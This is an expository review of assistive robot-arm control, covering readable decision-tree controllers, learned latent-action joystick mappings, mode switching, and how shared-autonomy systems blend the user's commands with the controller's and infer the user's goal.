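Suppose the hand is 45 centimetres from the left cup and 38 from the right one, and the user pushes the stick to −0.6. This is below −0.2, so the arm moves towards the left cup. The user then lets go, and the stick returns to 0 while the hand is in almost the same place. The stick is now between −0.2 and 0.2, neither cup is within 8 centimetres, and the right cup is nearer, so the arm turns back towards the right cup.

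Anyone who has read the tree can foresee this. They can hold the stick until the hand is closer to the left cup, or ask the designer to add a question about which way the user last pushed. Without the tree, a user would discover the problem by watching the arm turn back, and might take a while to work out that letting go had caused it.

The tree is short partly because its leaves omit so much detail. "Move towards the left cup" stands for a separate program that coordinates seven joints, and the tree doesn't show where the elbow will go or how the hand will get round the sugar bowl.

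### Predicting the output and noticing mistakes

People find short rules easier to trace. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which 15 people worked out what a tree, a list of rules and a network, each controlling the cart and pole, would do in five states. They were significantly faster with the tree or the list, and rated both as easier to interpret and use, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. When participants later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up.

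A person who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when that output is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured the two abilities separately in four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

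In the first two experiments, the people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They only had to remember $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, plus a constant. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups, including those who saw no weights.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights made no difference. In the fourth, seeing the weights again kept people closer to the bad prediction, unless a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh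 and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was.

The researchers themselves did use the weights to find apartments that the model would misprice. Bastani and colleagues similarly found and fixed the flaw in their Pong tree before anyone relied on it. A readable rule seems most useful to someone who has time to study it in advance.

The user of a robot arm knows which cup they want, which gives them an advantage over participants in the price experiments, who didn't know the right answer. If the cup is on the left and the user can predict that the arm is about to turn right, they know this is a mistake. The advantage disappears for mistakes that have nothing to do with the user's wishes, such as a grip too weak for a full cup. The price experiments also didn't involve a moving machine, so they can't show whether people could use a rule in time.

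Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested readable rules in live teamwork. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with a computer-controlled partner, four times in each of two kitchens. One group saw the partner's decision tree between rounds, while another played with the same tree but never saw it. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores, although the trees had only two and three leaves. People may be able to work out such small trees by playing, and groups of ten may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

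People who could edit the tree between rounds did significantly better than either of these groups in one kitchen, but not in the other. Editing can prevent a mistake from happening again, though it can't correct a reach already under way. In the tree for the two cups, for example, adding a question about the last push would prevent the same mistake later. Editing may not suit everyone, since participants disagreed widely about how usable the editing screen was, and in one kitchen those who already knew decision trees improved more.

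People paired with a neural network they could not inspect outscored people paired with the tree, whether or not they could see the tree. This is weak evidence against readability, because the network was already the better player. With simulated partners, the network had scored 403 and the tree 315 in one kitchen, and 295 and 171 in the other.

Newer work has added little evidence from people. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning traced a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 people. Neither study had a comparison group, so neither can show that the tree helped. The 50 people also seem to have traced an outdated tree. The questions they were asked give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which appear in the 2025 tree, but the 2026 tree tests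 feature 13 first.

Other researchers measure readability without testing it on people. Kohler and colleagues write each rule out as a plain sequence of steps, then measure how long a computer takes to run it and how much space the rule takes up. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) count the leaves of their decision trees and say that user studies are still necessary. *Scheduling That Speaks* and *DiPRL* (2026), another paper on learned programs, leave tests with people to future work.

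### What a short rule costs

Trees can match networks on simple problems but often fall behind on complicated machines. Ringer and Tokic extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves from networks trained on standard simulated tasks:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running on two legs (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
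| Walking on two legs (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The running and walking robots, with 17 inputs and six motors each, are more like a seven-joint arm than the cart is. A larger tree can recover much of the loss. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for HalfCheetah that kept 96% of its network's score, though the network was weaker than the one in the table. The tree had 9,757 nodes, which would fill about 240 pages at 40 nodes to a page.

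Ringer and Tokic shorten trees by pruning. They count how often the controller reaches each part of the tree, remove the least-visited parts and run the controller again. If the score falls too far, they restore those parts and try removing smaller groups. They cut the cart-and-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. On a version of the spacecraft task with continuous engine power, the full tree earned 90% of the network's score and one with 32 leaves earned 78%.

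Cutting the rarely visited parts of a controller is risky when it moves an arm near someone's face. The branch that stops the hand when the user suddenly leans forward might run only once a month. Ringer and Tokic know that some rarely visited parts are essential, and their check on the score should protect those parts, but only if the emergency occurs during the test runs.

A printed tree may also be shorter than the one the controller runs. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to three levels but tested the full ones. The three comparisons for the falling spacecraft come from a printed tree, so the full tree might make more comparisons and select a different engine.

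The more numbers a controller takes in, the harder it is to find a good short rule. Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 extracted rules and found that no single kind was best for every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and simplicity for Pong, which has 20 inputs, and a small neural network did for the spacecraft. On Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, none of their rules reached the score that counted as solving the game.

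A camera image has far more inputs than that, so designers usually have another program summarise it first. Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man tree receives 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Anyone with the number can check this, but nobody knows what feature 13 stands for, so a player looking at the screen can't predict the result. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain one of the tree's decisions in plain English, and the explanation was that feature 13 was above its threshold while two others were below theirs. The spacecraft tree is readable because its inputs are familiar quantities such as speed and angle.

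The tree for the two cups also has familiar inputs, but on a real arm the distances would come from a camera and a network trained to recognise cups. If that network mistakes the sugar bowl for the left cup, the arm will reach for the bowl even if the user traces every step of the tree correctly.

### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards?

If a short rule performs badly, a designer can leave the network in control and try to explain its behaviour. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should instead build models people can read from the start, because explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and says that most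 people never try to build a readable one.

Small trees did as well as networks on Pong and the cart, which supports the complaint. The walking robot better supports the other side, because its tree earned less than half the network's score. A readable controller that keeps letting the robot fall is no safer than an opaque one that keeps it upright.

One common kind of explanation gives each input a Shapley value, which measures how much the input contributed to a decision, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Qian and colleagues found that vertical velocity contributed most to the decisions of their spacecraft networks. This shows which inputs a network responds to, but a user who wants to anticipate the network needs to know what it will do at a given speed.

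A surrogate, another kind of explanation, is a readable rule fitted to imitate the network. For one spacecraft network, Qian and colleagues' tree chose the same action in 78% of states. If such a tree only explained the network's actions while the network stayed in control, it would give the wrong action in 22% of states, or about 11 times a second in a loop running at 50 cycles a second. High agreement doesn't guarantee good performance either. When the tree flew the craft, it scored 46% as much as the network, while a set of linear rules that agreed with the network in only 73% of states scored 198% as much. Agreement counts every state equally, although one mistake at touchdown can matter more than a hundred in mid-air. VIPER's weights address the same problem.

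In Bastani and colleagues' work, the extracted tree replaces the network, so anyone who reads the tree is reading the controller itself. This is compatible with Rudin's position even though the tree came from an opaque model. Rudin's objection applies when the network still controls the machine and the tree only describes it. The experiments with people do not settle the dispute, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and Paleja and colleagues compared readable models with unexplained opaque ones.

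A designer can combine learned networks with a short rule in the same arm. The networks could find the cups and coordinate the joints, while the rule determines when the arm follows the stick, when it continues alone and when it stops. Users could then learn the part of the arm's behavior they most need to predict, although they would still have to watch for errors in detecting the cups and moving the arm.

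## How can a few commands steer a machine with many joints?

A short rule can determine when an arm follows the joystick, but the user still has only two axes to control seven joints. Users usually handle this by switching between modes, as on the Jaco arm. Each mode is simple, and together they cover every direction in which the hand can move or turn.

### What switching costs

Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a Jaco arm at home every day. Eating and other basic tasks took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. They found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and staff at Kinova, which makes the arm, agreed that forgetting could be "a real nightmare". The same push of the joystick may slide the hand across the table in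 one mode and roll the wrist in another, so someone who means to move a full cup to the left may pour it out.

The researchers then timed six able-bodied people who used a similar arm to dial a phone number, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Switching modes took 17.4% of their time, counting the pauses in joystick movement before and after each switch. They averaged more than 100 switches in about half an hour and did not get significantly faster at switching. One mode required pressing two buttons together, and releasing them unevenly could select a different mode.

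Removing the pauses would save about a sixth of the time but would not help with motions that need axes from several modes at once. One participant complained that circular motion was hard because moving the hand along an arc took many switches and small adjustments.

Better feedback can reduce mode errors. *Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a man with quadriplegia who drove a mobile robot with head movements and changed modes with patterns of mouse clicks. A laptop played a sound at every change, so he no longer had to remember which mode the robot was in, although he still had to switch modes.

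### Learning what two numbers should do

Losey and colleagues' pouring robot has no modes. Its stick controls what they call latent actions, a few numbers that a network learns to translate into coordinated motion of all the joints. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning latent actions to control assistive robots*, describe the method in full:

1. Hand-guided demonstrations supply pairs (s, a), where s is the arm's state and a is the list of seven joint velocities at that moment.
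2. A neural network called the encoder compresses each pair into two numbers, z = ψ(s, a).
3. A second network, the decoder, receives these two numbers and the state, and tries to reconstruct the seven velocities: â = φ(z, s).
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error ‖a − â‖². Everything about a motion that the state doesn't already determine has to pass through two numbers, so the networks learn to keep the differences that matter most. An extra penalty discourages irregular values of z.
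5. The designers discard the encoder and connect the joystick to the decoder. The stick's position now serves as z.

The decoder needs the state because two numbers can't describe every motion an arm makes during a task. In one simulation, an arm with five joints traced a wave in response to a single command. Networks that didn't receive the state had about the same error as a fixed linear mapping, while those that did had less than 4% of that error.

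A mapping can reproduce the recordings and still make the arm unpleasant to control, so Losey and colleagues ask for three more properties. They write T(s, a) for the state that follows when the arm takes action a in state s.

Controllability means that the user can steer from any recorded state to any other. For every such pair, s_i and s_j, there must be a series of commands z₁, …, z_K that leads from s_i to s_j, with each step given by

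s_k = T(s_{k−1}, φ(z_k, s_{k−1}))

A mapping that can tip a cup but can't bring it upright again fails this test. The definition covers only recorded states, so a mapping that meets it may still fail in positions that nobody demonstrated.

Consistency means that the same push has similar effects in nearby states:

d(T(s₁, φ(z, s₁)), T(s₂, φ(z, s₂))) < ε whenever ‖s₁ − s₂‖ < δ

Here ε and δ are small, and d measures whatever matters for the task, such as the tilt of the cup. A mapping is inconsistent if holding the stick to the right moves the hand right, then briefly left, then right again.

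Scaling means that larger commands produce larger movements:

‖s − s′‖ → ∞ as ‖z‖ → ∞, where s′ = T(s, φ(z, s))

Within the arm's physical limits, a harder push on the control should move the arm further. A mapping from commands to motion fails this requirement if a light touch and a full push tip a cup equally fast.

Consistency and scaling help users anticipate how the arm will move, because what they learn from one push carries over to the next. Controllability determines which mistakes they can correct.

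### What two components leave out

The cost of reducing seven joints to two commands is easiest to see with a linear mapping. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions in which data vary most. From recorded joint velocities it can produce two fixed lists of seven numbers, h₁ and h₂. If x is how far the user pushes the stick forward and y how far they push it left, the joint velocities are

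q̇ = x·h₁ + y·h₂

Suppose someone records reaches to cups at different distances, some to the left and some to the right. The arm's shoulder is level with the cups, and the hand never tilts. The joints, in order, turn the base, raise the shoulder, twist the upper arm, bend the elbow, twist the forearm, tilt the wrist and roll the hand. In simplified numbers, the two components might be:

h₁ = (0, −1, 0, 2, 0, −1, 0)

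h₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Pushing the stick forward lowers the upper arm, straightens the elbow twice as fast and tilts the wrist to compensate. If the upper arm and forearm are equally long, the hand slides straight out from the shoulder and stays level. Pushing left turns the whole arm at its base. If one unit of speed is 10 degrees a second, pushing the stick halfway forward and fully left turns the base at 10 degrees a second, the shoulder at −5, the elbow at 10 and the wrist at −5. The other three joints stay still.

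These two axes are enough to reach any cup in the recordings, but not to pour. Pouring requires rolling the hand, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and both axes have a zero in the last position.

They can't lift the hand either. The arm could do this by raising the shoulder and tilting the wrist down to keep the hand level, a motion written as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0). h₁ uses both joints, but multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the lift and adding the results gives −1 + 1 = 0. The sum for h₂ is also 0. The lift is therefore at right angles to every motion the stick can command, so no push moves the arm even part of the way. This mapping keeps two of the seven independent motions the joints allow.

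If the sugar bowl is between the hand and the left cup, a user with ordinary modes can switch to the mode that raises the hand and go over the bowl. With the two components, the user can stop, back off or swing around the side, but can't go over. Cutting the controller's assistance to zero doesn't help, because the user's own command still passes through the mapping. An override therefore gives the user full authority only over the motions that the mapping can produce.

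A mapping that changes with the arm's state is less restrictive. It still offers only two independent motions at any moment, but these change as the arm moves, so a series of pushes may reach a position that no single push leads towards. Similarly, a car can't move sideways, but a driver can bring it to the kerb by going back and forth. These extra movements take time and space, which a user may not have when the arm is about to hit a sugar bowl.

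In *Learning State Conditioned Linear Mappings for Low-Dimensional Control of Robotic Manipulators*, Przystupa, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2024) compared fixed and changing mappings. Their changing linear mapping is q̇ = H(q)·a, where q̇ is the joint velocities, a is the stick's position, and H is a table of seven rows and two columns that a neural network recomputes for every set of joint angles q. Thirteen people tried it, a fixed two-component mapping, and a decoder of the kind Losey and colleagues use. The fixed mapping worked well for pushing objects off a table, but it often failed when people had to pick up a bottle and set it down elsewhere, because reaching for the bottle and carrying it take different motions. The changing linear mapping was significantly more successful on that task.

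The team attributed the decoder's poor performance to two problems. The arm could move while the stick was at rest, because nothing in the network forces a zero command to produce zero motion. The arm also became unpredictable when people moved it beyond the recorded positions, and sometimes every push seemed to move the hand away from the bottle. Losey and colleagues had already seen a participant accidentally turn the arm upside down while trying to pour flour and then fail to steer it back.

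The linear form prevents the drifting, because H multiplied by zero is zero. It also makes mistakes easier to undo. If the user makes a push a and then the opposite push −a, the arm ends up within L·‖a‖ times the distance it first moved from its starting point, where L limits how quickly H changes as the arm moves. With L = 1 and a push of 0.5, the opposite push recovers at least half the distance. (The proof covers a single control step each way.)

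### Do people do better without modes?

Losey and colleagues compared latent actions with existing methods in studies of about ten non-disabled people each. In one study, participants steered a fork over one of three marshmallows and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. They were faster and used the joystick less than people with conventional goal assistance, but the figures for conventional assistance came from an earlier dataset with different participants.

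In a cooking study, eleven people used a robot arm to pour eggs and flour into a bowl, add an apple and stir. Each person did this once using latent actions with a single two-axis joystick, and once using direct control with two such joysticks and a button for switching between moving and turning the hand. The latent-action mapping was trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. People finished sooner and found the task easier with latent actions, but they didn't clearly prefer them and said they enjoyed the greater freedom of direct control.

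Later results from the University of Alberta are less favourable. When 14 people poured beans from a cup, Przystupa and colleagues found no significant difference in success between their linear mapping and ordinary mode switching, although mode switching took about 18 switches per attempt. In *Investigating the Benefits of Nonlinear Action Maps in Data-Driven Teleoperation* (2024), Przystupa, Gidel and colleagues had 15 people pick up a cup, empty it and throw it away. Workload did not differ significantly between three learned mappings and mode switching, even though everyone used mode switching first and had therefore practised the task before trying the learned mappings. People also tended to move straight to the next target instead of following the demonstrated motions, even after watching videos of them. The team concluded that learned mappings need more work before real use.

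Designers can also improve the modes themselves. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Point and Go*, designed a mode in which a forward push moves the hand horizontally wherever the gripper points, a sideways push swings the wrist to point it elsewhere, and a twist of the stick raises or lowers the hand. A second mode turns the hand, which returns to its earlier orientation if the user lets go of the stick before leaving the mode. Eleven non-disabled people compared this design with ordinary modes and with the linear mapping from Alberta, whose lead developer was on the team. Their average times, in seconds, were:

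| Task | Ordinary modes | Redesigned modes | Learned mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a banana to a bowl | 107 | 63 | 51 |
| Fetch a cereal box and pour | 136 | 107 | 146 |
| Open a cabinet door | 93 | 60 | 184 |

The 12-second gap between the learned mapping and the redesigned modes was not significant on the banana task, but the learned mapping was much slower on the other two tasks. People struggled to line up the gripper with the cabinet handle and then to pull the door around its hinge. Wang and colleagues suspect that two dimensions did not give people full control over the harder tasks. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the modes used three joystick axes and the learned mapping used only two.

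For tasks that nobody has demonstrated, Losey and colleagues suggest returning to direct control and using the resulting motions to retrain the mapping. A button for direct control would restore the directions of motion that the mapping leaves out, but users would again have to switch between modes.

### Assistance for precise work

Latent actions alone make precise work difficult, because any wobble of the stick becomes a wobble of the arm. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) therefore adds a pull towards the inferred goal. It also gives the decoder the machine's belief b, which is the probability it assigns to each goal, so the user's command becomes φ(z, s, b). While no food on the table is clearly the most probable goal, the stick steers between the foods. Once the tofu has a high probability, the same stick controls how the fork cuts or stabs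 it.

This change in the stick's meaning can stop a user from switching goals. Suppose the machine assigns a high probability to the right-hand cup, and the user then decides on the left one. The stick may now control only how the machine grasps the right-hand cup. In simulations, users who changed their minds late could not steer away from the first cup.

Jeon and colleagues address this during training. For each state and belief, they estimate p(g), the share of stick positions that lead towards goal g, and add this term to the error that training minimises:

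λ · Σ p(g)·log p(g)

where λ sets how much the term counts. If 99 of 100 stick positions lead to the right-hand cup, the sum is −0.06. If half lead to each cup, it is −0.69, so training favours mappings that leave a way out. With this term, simulated users could switch cups, but no one has reported the same test with people.

Losey and colleagues tested latent actions combined with goal assistance with ten non-disabled people. The participants cut and picked up tofu, and they stabbed a marshmallow, scooped it through icing and dipped it in rice. They finished faster with the combination than with either method alone. When they used direct control with goal assistance, they kept the fork in its stabbing position even for scooping, but they turned it when they used latent actions.

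Two men with disabilities, aged 28 and 42, then did similar tasks from home, using an on-screen joystick and live video. Both had used assistive robot arms for years. The marshmallow dessert took each of them over five minutes with direct control and under two with the combined method. Direct control came without goal assistance, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the time saved was due to latent actions. The tasks also matched the demonstrations the robot had learned from, so neither man had to make it do something new.

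### Which way should the user push?

One of the men was unsure at first what the joystick's directions meant, but found them intuitive after a minute or two. Training identifies useful motions but doesn't determine which push of the joystick should produce which motion. In their early work, Losey and colleagues manually rotated the mapping so that, for example, moving the joystick up and down controlled pouring.

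The 2021 version can instead use another network, z = f(u, s), to learn how each user expects the stick to move the robot, where u is the stick's position. The user watches the robot make a few motions and shows how they would push the stick to get each one. Because a few examples can't cover every position, training also builds in three expectations: pushing twice as hard moves the hand twice as far, the opposite push brings it back, and the same push does similar things in nearby positions.

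Ten non-disabled people answered between seven and 30 such questions, depending on the task. They strongly preferred the personalised directions to the original mapping, and with them they finished faster and spent less time undoing movements. When the network learned from the answers alone, without the built-in expectations, some people got stuck while steering around an obstacle because no push led in the direction they wanted. A bad alignment can thus block directions that the decoder offers, though even a good alignment can't add directions that the decoder lacks. The two men with disabilities did not try this version because their time was limited.

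### Adding pictures and words

A decoder can also use other information to interpret a push of the stick. *Learning Visually Guided Latent Actions for Assistive Teleoperation* (2021) adds camera images, so the mapping depends on which objects are nearby and where they are. People can then control the arm with a single axis. *LILA* (2021) adds language. The user describes the task, and the stick then controls motions that suit it.

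Spoken commands could restore some of the lost corrections. If the demonstrations included lifting, a user facing the sugar bowl might say "lift the hand" and then raise it with the stick. But speaking takes longer than pushing a stick, and some people who need a robotic arm cannot speak.

*LAMS* (Tao and Yang, 2025) keeps the ordinary modes and has a large language model choose among them according to the task. It needs no demonstrations and improves by learning from users' manual switches. In a study with ten people, it reduced manual switching, and participants preferred it to the alternatives. Because the modes are the ordinary ones, users keep every direction of movement, but the effect of a push can now change without the user pressing anything.

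Herlant and colleagues addressed this problem in a simpler program, where users moved a dot around a screen in one of two modes, horizontal or vertical. The program switched to the faster mode whenever the dot entered a new region, and users could switch back at once. Users said the program mostly switched where they would have done so themselves. But a dot with two modes is much easier to predict than an arm with seven joints, and an unexpected switch on a screen can't cause a physical accident such as a spill.

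## Who wins when the user and the controller disagree?

The arbitration rule sets how much the user's joystick input counts relative to the controller's own command. It matters most when the controller is heading for the wrong cup. A determined user can then override the controller by outweighing its command, or correct it by changing its estimate of the goal. Correction works only if the controller infers the right goal from the user's pushes.

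### Averaging the two commands

The commonest rule is linear blending:

u* = a·(robot) + (1 − a)·(user)

Here u* is the command that reaches the motors, and a is the robot's share, between 0 and 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls the rule a de facto standard and lists many wheelchair projects that use it.

Suppose the robot commands +1, full speed towards the right-hand cup, and the user commands −1, full speed the other way. The result is a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1:

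| Robot's share | Resulting speed | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | Turns back at half speed |
| 0.5 | 0 | Stalls |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | Creeps on towards the wrong cup |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | Continues at just over half speed |
| 0.99 | +0.98 | Continues almost as if nobody were pushing |

More generally, let R be the robot's speed in the unwanted direction and U the fastest speed the user can command in the opposite direction. The hand turns back only if (1 − a)·U > a·R, which means

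a < U / (U + R)

If the user and the robot can command the same top speed, the robot's share of control has to stay below one half for the user to be able to override it. If the robot's top speed is half the user's, the limit rises to two thirds, so a designer can protect the override by slowing the robot as well as by reducing its share. The override is reliable only if the robot's share stays below the limit wherever the arm is and whatever the controller has inferred.

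The condition for the user to override the controller also has to hold in every direction. On an arm with modes, if the joystick is set to move the hand horizontally, the user can't command it up or down, so U is zero in those directions. If the controller then lowers the hand onto a full cup, the user can't raise the hand without switching modes, however small the robot's share of control is.

Some designers cap the robot's share of control to keep the user in charge. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) sets the cap at 0.8 so that the human "always has some control". But if the robot steers towards the wrong cup at the user's top speed, a user who pushes back as hard as possible still travels towards that cup at 0.6 of full speed. The user can override the robot only if its commanded speed is less than a quarter of the user's top speed.

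In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), the user's and robot's commands are blended to set only the direction of motion, while the joystick sets the speed. If the two commands are exactly opposed and the robot's share of the blend is above one half, the arm moves toward the robot's goal, and pushing the joystick harder gets it there faster. The user can compensate by letting go of the joystick, which stops the arm except very close to the goal, or by changing the robot's share, which is possible at any point in the task.

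Averaging can also go wrong when both commands are sensible. If the sugar bowl is straight ahead, the user may steer left around it while the controller steers right, and the average of the two goes straight into the bowl. Javdani and colleagues criticise blending because it combines two decisions without evaluating the resulting motion.

### Guessing the goal from noisy pushes

Many controllers give themselves a larger share when they are surer of the user's goal. They usually estimate it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies how likely each goal seemed at first by how well it explains each push:

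P(goal | pushes) ∝ P(goal) · P(push 1 | goal) · P(push 2 | goal) · …

The program then scales the results so that they add up to 1. It needs a model of noisy users, because people slip, take detours and overshoot. Suppose someone who wants the left-hand cup pushes left 60% of the time, forward 30% and right 10%, and someone who wants the right-hand cup does the reverse. The user wants the left-hand cup but begins with two pushes to the right to get round the sugar bowl:

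| Push | Probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| Right | 86% |
| Right | 97% |
| Left | 86% |

After the first push, the right-hand cup scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the left-hand cup 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which gives the right-hand cup a probability of 86%. The third push is the first towards the left-hand cup, which the user wants, but the controller still gives the right-hand cup 86%. If the robot's share of control equalled that probability, the hand would keep moving right at 0.71 of full speed despite a full push to the left. The user would need a second push to the left to bring the estimate back to 50% and a third to make the left-hand cup the more likely one.

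Old evidence is less of an obstacle if the model allows for people changing their minds. In Brooks and Szafir's model, the intended grasp can change from one step to the next. With a 10% chance of a change between pushes, the same three pushes leave the right-hand cup with a probability of 52% instead of 86%. But a single slip can then undo a correct guess.

Javdani and colleagues calculate the probability of a push from its cost:

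P(push | goal) = exp(V − Q)

V is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the present position, and Q is the cost if the user makes this push first. A push that wastes effort on the way to a cup is therefore evidence that the user doesn't want that cup. The program uses only the user's pushes as evidence. If it also used the hand's path, the robot's own motion towards the right-hand cup would look like evidence that the user wanted it, so acting on a wrong guess would seem to confirm it.

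Users can make their goals easier to infer by exaggerating their movements, just as a robot can with legible motion. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, trained four people to do this while they steered a robot arm with their own arm movements. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the program's average score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. For four others, who controlled a simulated robot with the proportions of a human arm, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. People understood what to do but found it hard with an arm unlike their own, and it may be harder still with a two-axis joystick.

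Exaggerating doesn't help a user whose goal is missing from the program's list. Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed goals, even if none of them fits. Suppose the user is reaching for a drawer, but the program's list has only a notepad and a roll of tape. If someone who wanted the notepad would push this way 1% of the time, and someone who wanted the tape would do so 0.01% of the time, the program assigns the notepad a probability of 99%.

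### When confidence sets the robot's share

Letting the robot's share grow with its confidence makes sense as long as confidence tracks accuracy. Dragan and colleagues used a measure based on distance, which Javdani and colleagues write as

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The controller's confidence is zero when the hand is D or more from every target, and it rises as the distance d to the closest one shrinks. Suppose D is 40 centimetres and the robot's share of control equals its confidence. At 30 centimetres from the wrong cup, the robot's share is 0.25, and a full push from the user turns the hand back. At 20 centimetres the share is 0.5 and the hand stalls. At 10 centimetres the share is 0.75 and the hand keeps moving towards the cup. The user therefore loses the ability to override the robot halfway through the approach, just as the mistake is becoming obvious. After that, the user can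 avoid the wrong cup only by changing the controller's guess.

To test the effects of disagreement between user and controller, Dragan and colleagues had eight students steer the robot HERB towards the farther of two objects. In half of the trials, the program had the correct goal. In the other half, it predicted whichever object was nearest, so it began with the wrong one. In a timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but levelled off before it took over completely. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold.

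Trials with wrong predictions took 30.1 seconds longer on average, and the timid mode was significantly better in these trials. The robot kept pursuing the wrong object until the user's movements pointed clearly to the other one. The aggressive mode helped with hard reaches when the prediction was right, but Dragan and colleagues estimated that it would save time overall only if fewer than 16% of predictions were wrong. That figure comes from eight people and two objects, so it is a rough guide at best.

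When the robot predicted correctly, some people followed its motion without realising that they were no longer in control. They had no reason to check, so they would not have found out until they needed control.

Designers have tried several ways to restore the user's override. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) guarantees each user a minimum share of control, set to suit that person, and raises it when the user's and robot's commands differ widely, so that the user can "break away". This works if the raised share satisfies the condition above. A small reduction in the robot's share is not enough. Under the formula in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, complete disagreement lowers a robot's share of 0.9 only to 0.77.

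*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) has the program measure how well the most likely goal explains the user's pushes, instead of how much more likely that goal is than the others. In the drawer example, the notepad is much more likely than the tape but explains the pushes badly, so the user should get more control.

### Helping with every goal at once

A program that waits until it is confident gives little help early on. Javdani and colleagues instead choose the assistance that has the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals:

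assistance = the action that minimises Σ P(goal) · Q(goal, action)

Q is the total cost of taking the action now and then heading for that goal. The method is called hindsight optimisation because it calculates each cost as if the true goal would become known right after the next step.

For example, two cups might stand 20 centimetres apart, with the hand 60 centimetres away and assistance that can move it at up to 10 centimetres a second. If the right-hand cup has a 70% probability of being the goal, the pulls towards the two cups add up to 9.9 centimetres a second forward but only 0.7 to the right, which a light push to the left easily outweighs. When the hand is 10 centimetres in front of the gap between the cups and the probability has risen to 90%, the sideways pull is 5.7 centimetres a second. The user can steer easily while the goal is uncertain but needs more effort later, although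 the assistance fades again very close to a likely grasp.

The program adds its assistance to the user's command instead of averaging the two, so the user can turn the hand back only by commanding a higher speed than the assistance does in the opposite direction. If both can reach full speed, opposing commands of −1 and +1 cancel and the hand stalls.

In a second study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people to use a robot arm to line up a fork with one of three bites of food. Blending based on confidence did not significantly improve success or speed over driving the arm without help. It assisted only 31% of the time, and its confidence took 29.4 seconds on average to get high enough for it to begin. Hindsight optimisation was significantly faster and more successful than either. People again felt less in control with it than with blending, but on this harder task they ranked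 it higher.

Users in the study also struggled to correct one kind of mistake. When the camera put a bite slightly in the wrong place, the assistance kept moving the fork back to that place "against the user's control". The program used pushes to infer which bite the user wanted, but not to correct the bite's position. Some people managed to line up the fork anyway, and Javdani and colleagues think this is why the success rate was slightly, though not significantly, higher than when the robot worked alone. They suggest detecting such struggles and reducing the assistance.

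### The nearest acceptable action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do not mix commands at all. Their program scores every possible action, discards those that are too much worse than the best one, and carries out whichever of the rest is closest to what the user asked for. An action is acceptable if

Q′(action) ≥ (1 − t) · Q′(best action)

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning estimates Q′, which is how much better an action is than the worst one available. The tolerance t runs from 0, where only the best action is acceptable, to 1, where every action is.

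Suppose the network scores moving right at 10, forward at 8, left at 4 and down into the table at 0. With a tolerance of 0.6, an action needs a score of at least 4, so a user's push to the left goes through unchanged. With a tolerance of 0.5, an action needs at least 5, so the arm moves forward instead, assuming the program counts that as the closest match. The program ignores how hard the user pushes. The arm will move left only if the scores change, which can happen because the network receives the user's command as an input. During training, it can learn that a push to the left usually means that moving left will earn a reward.

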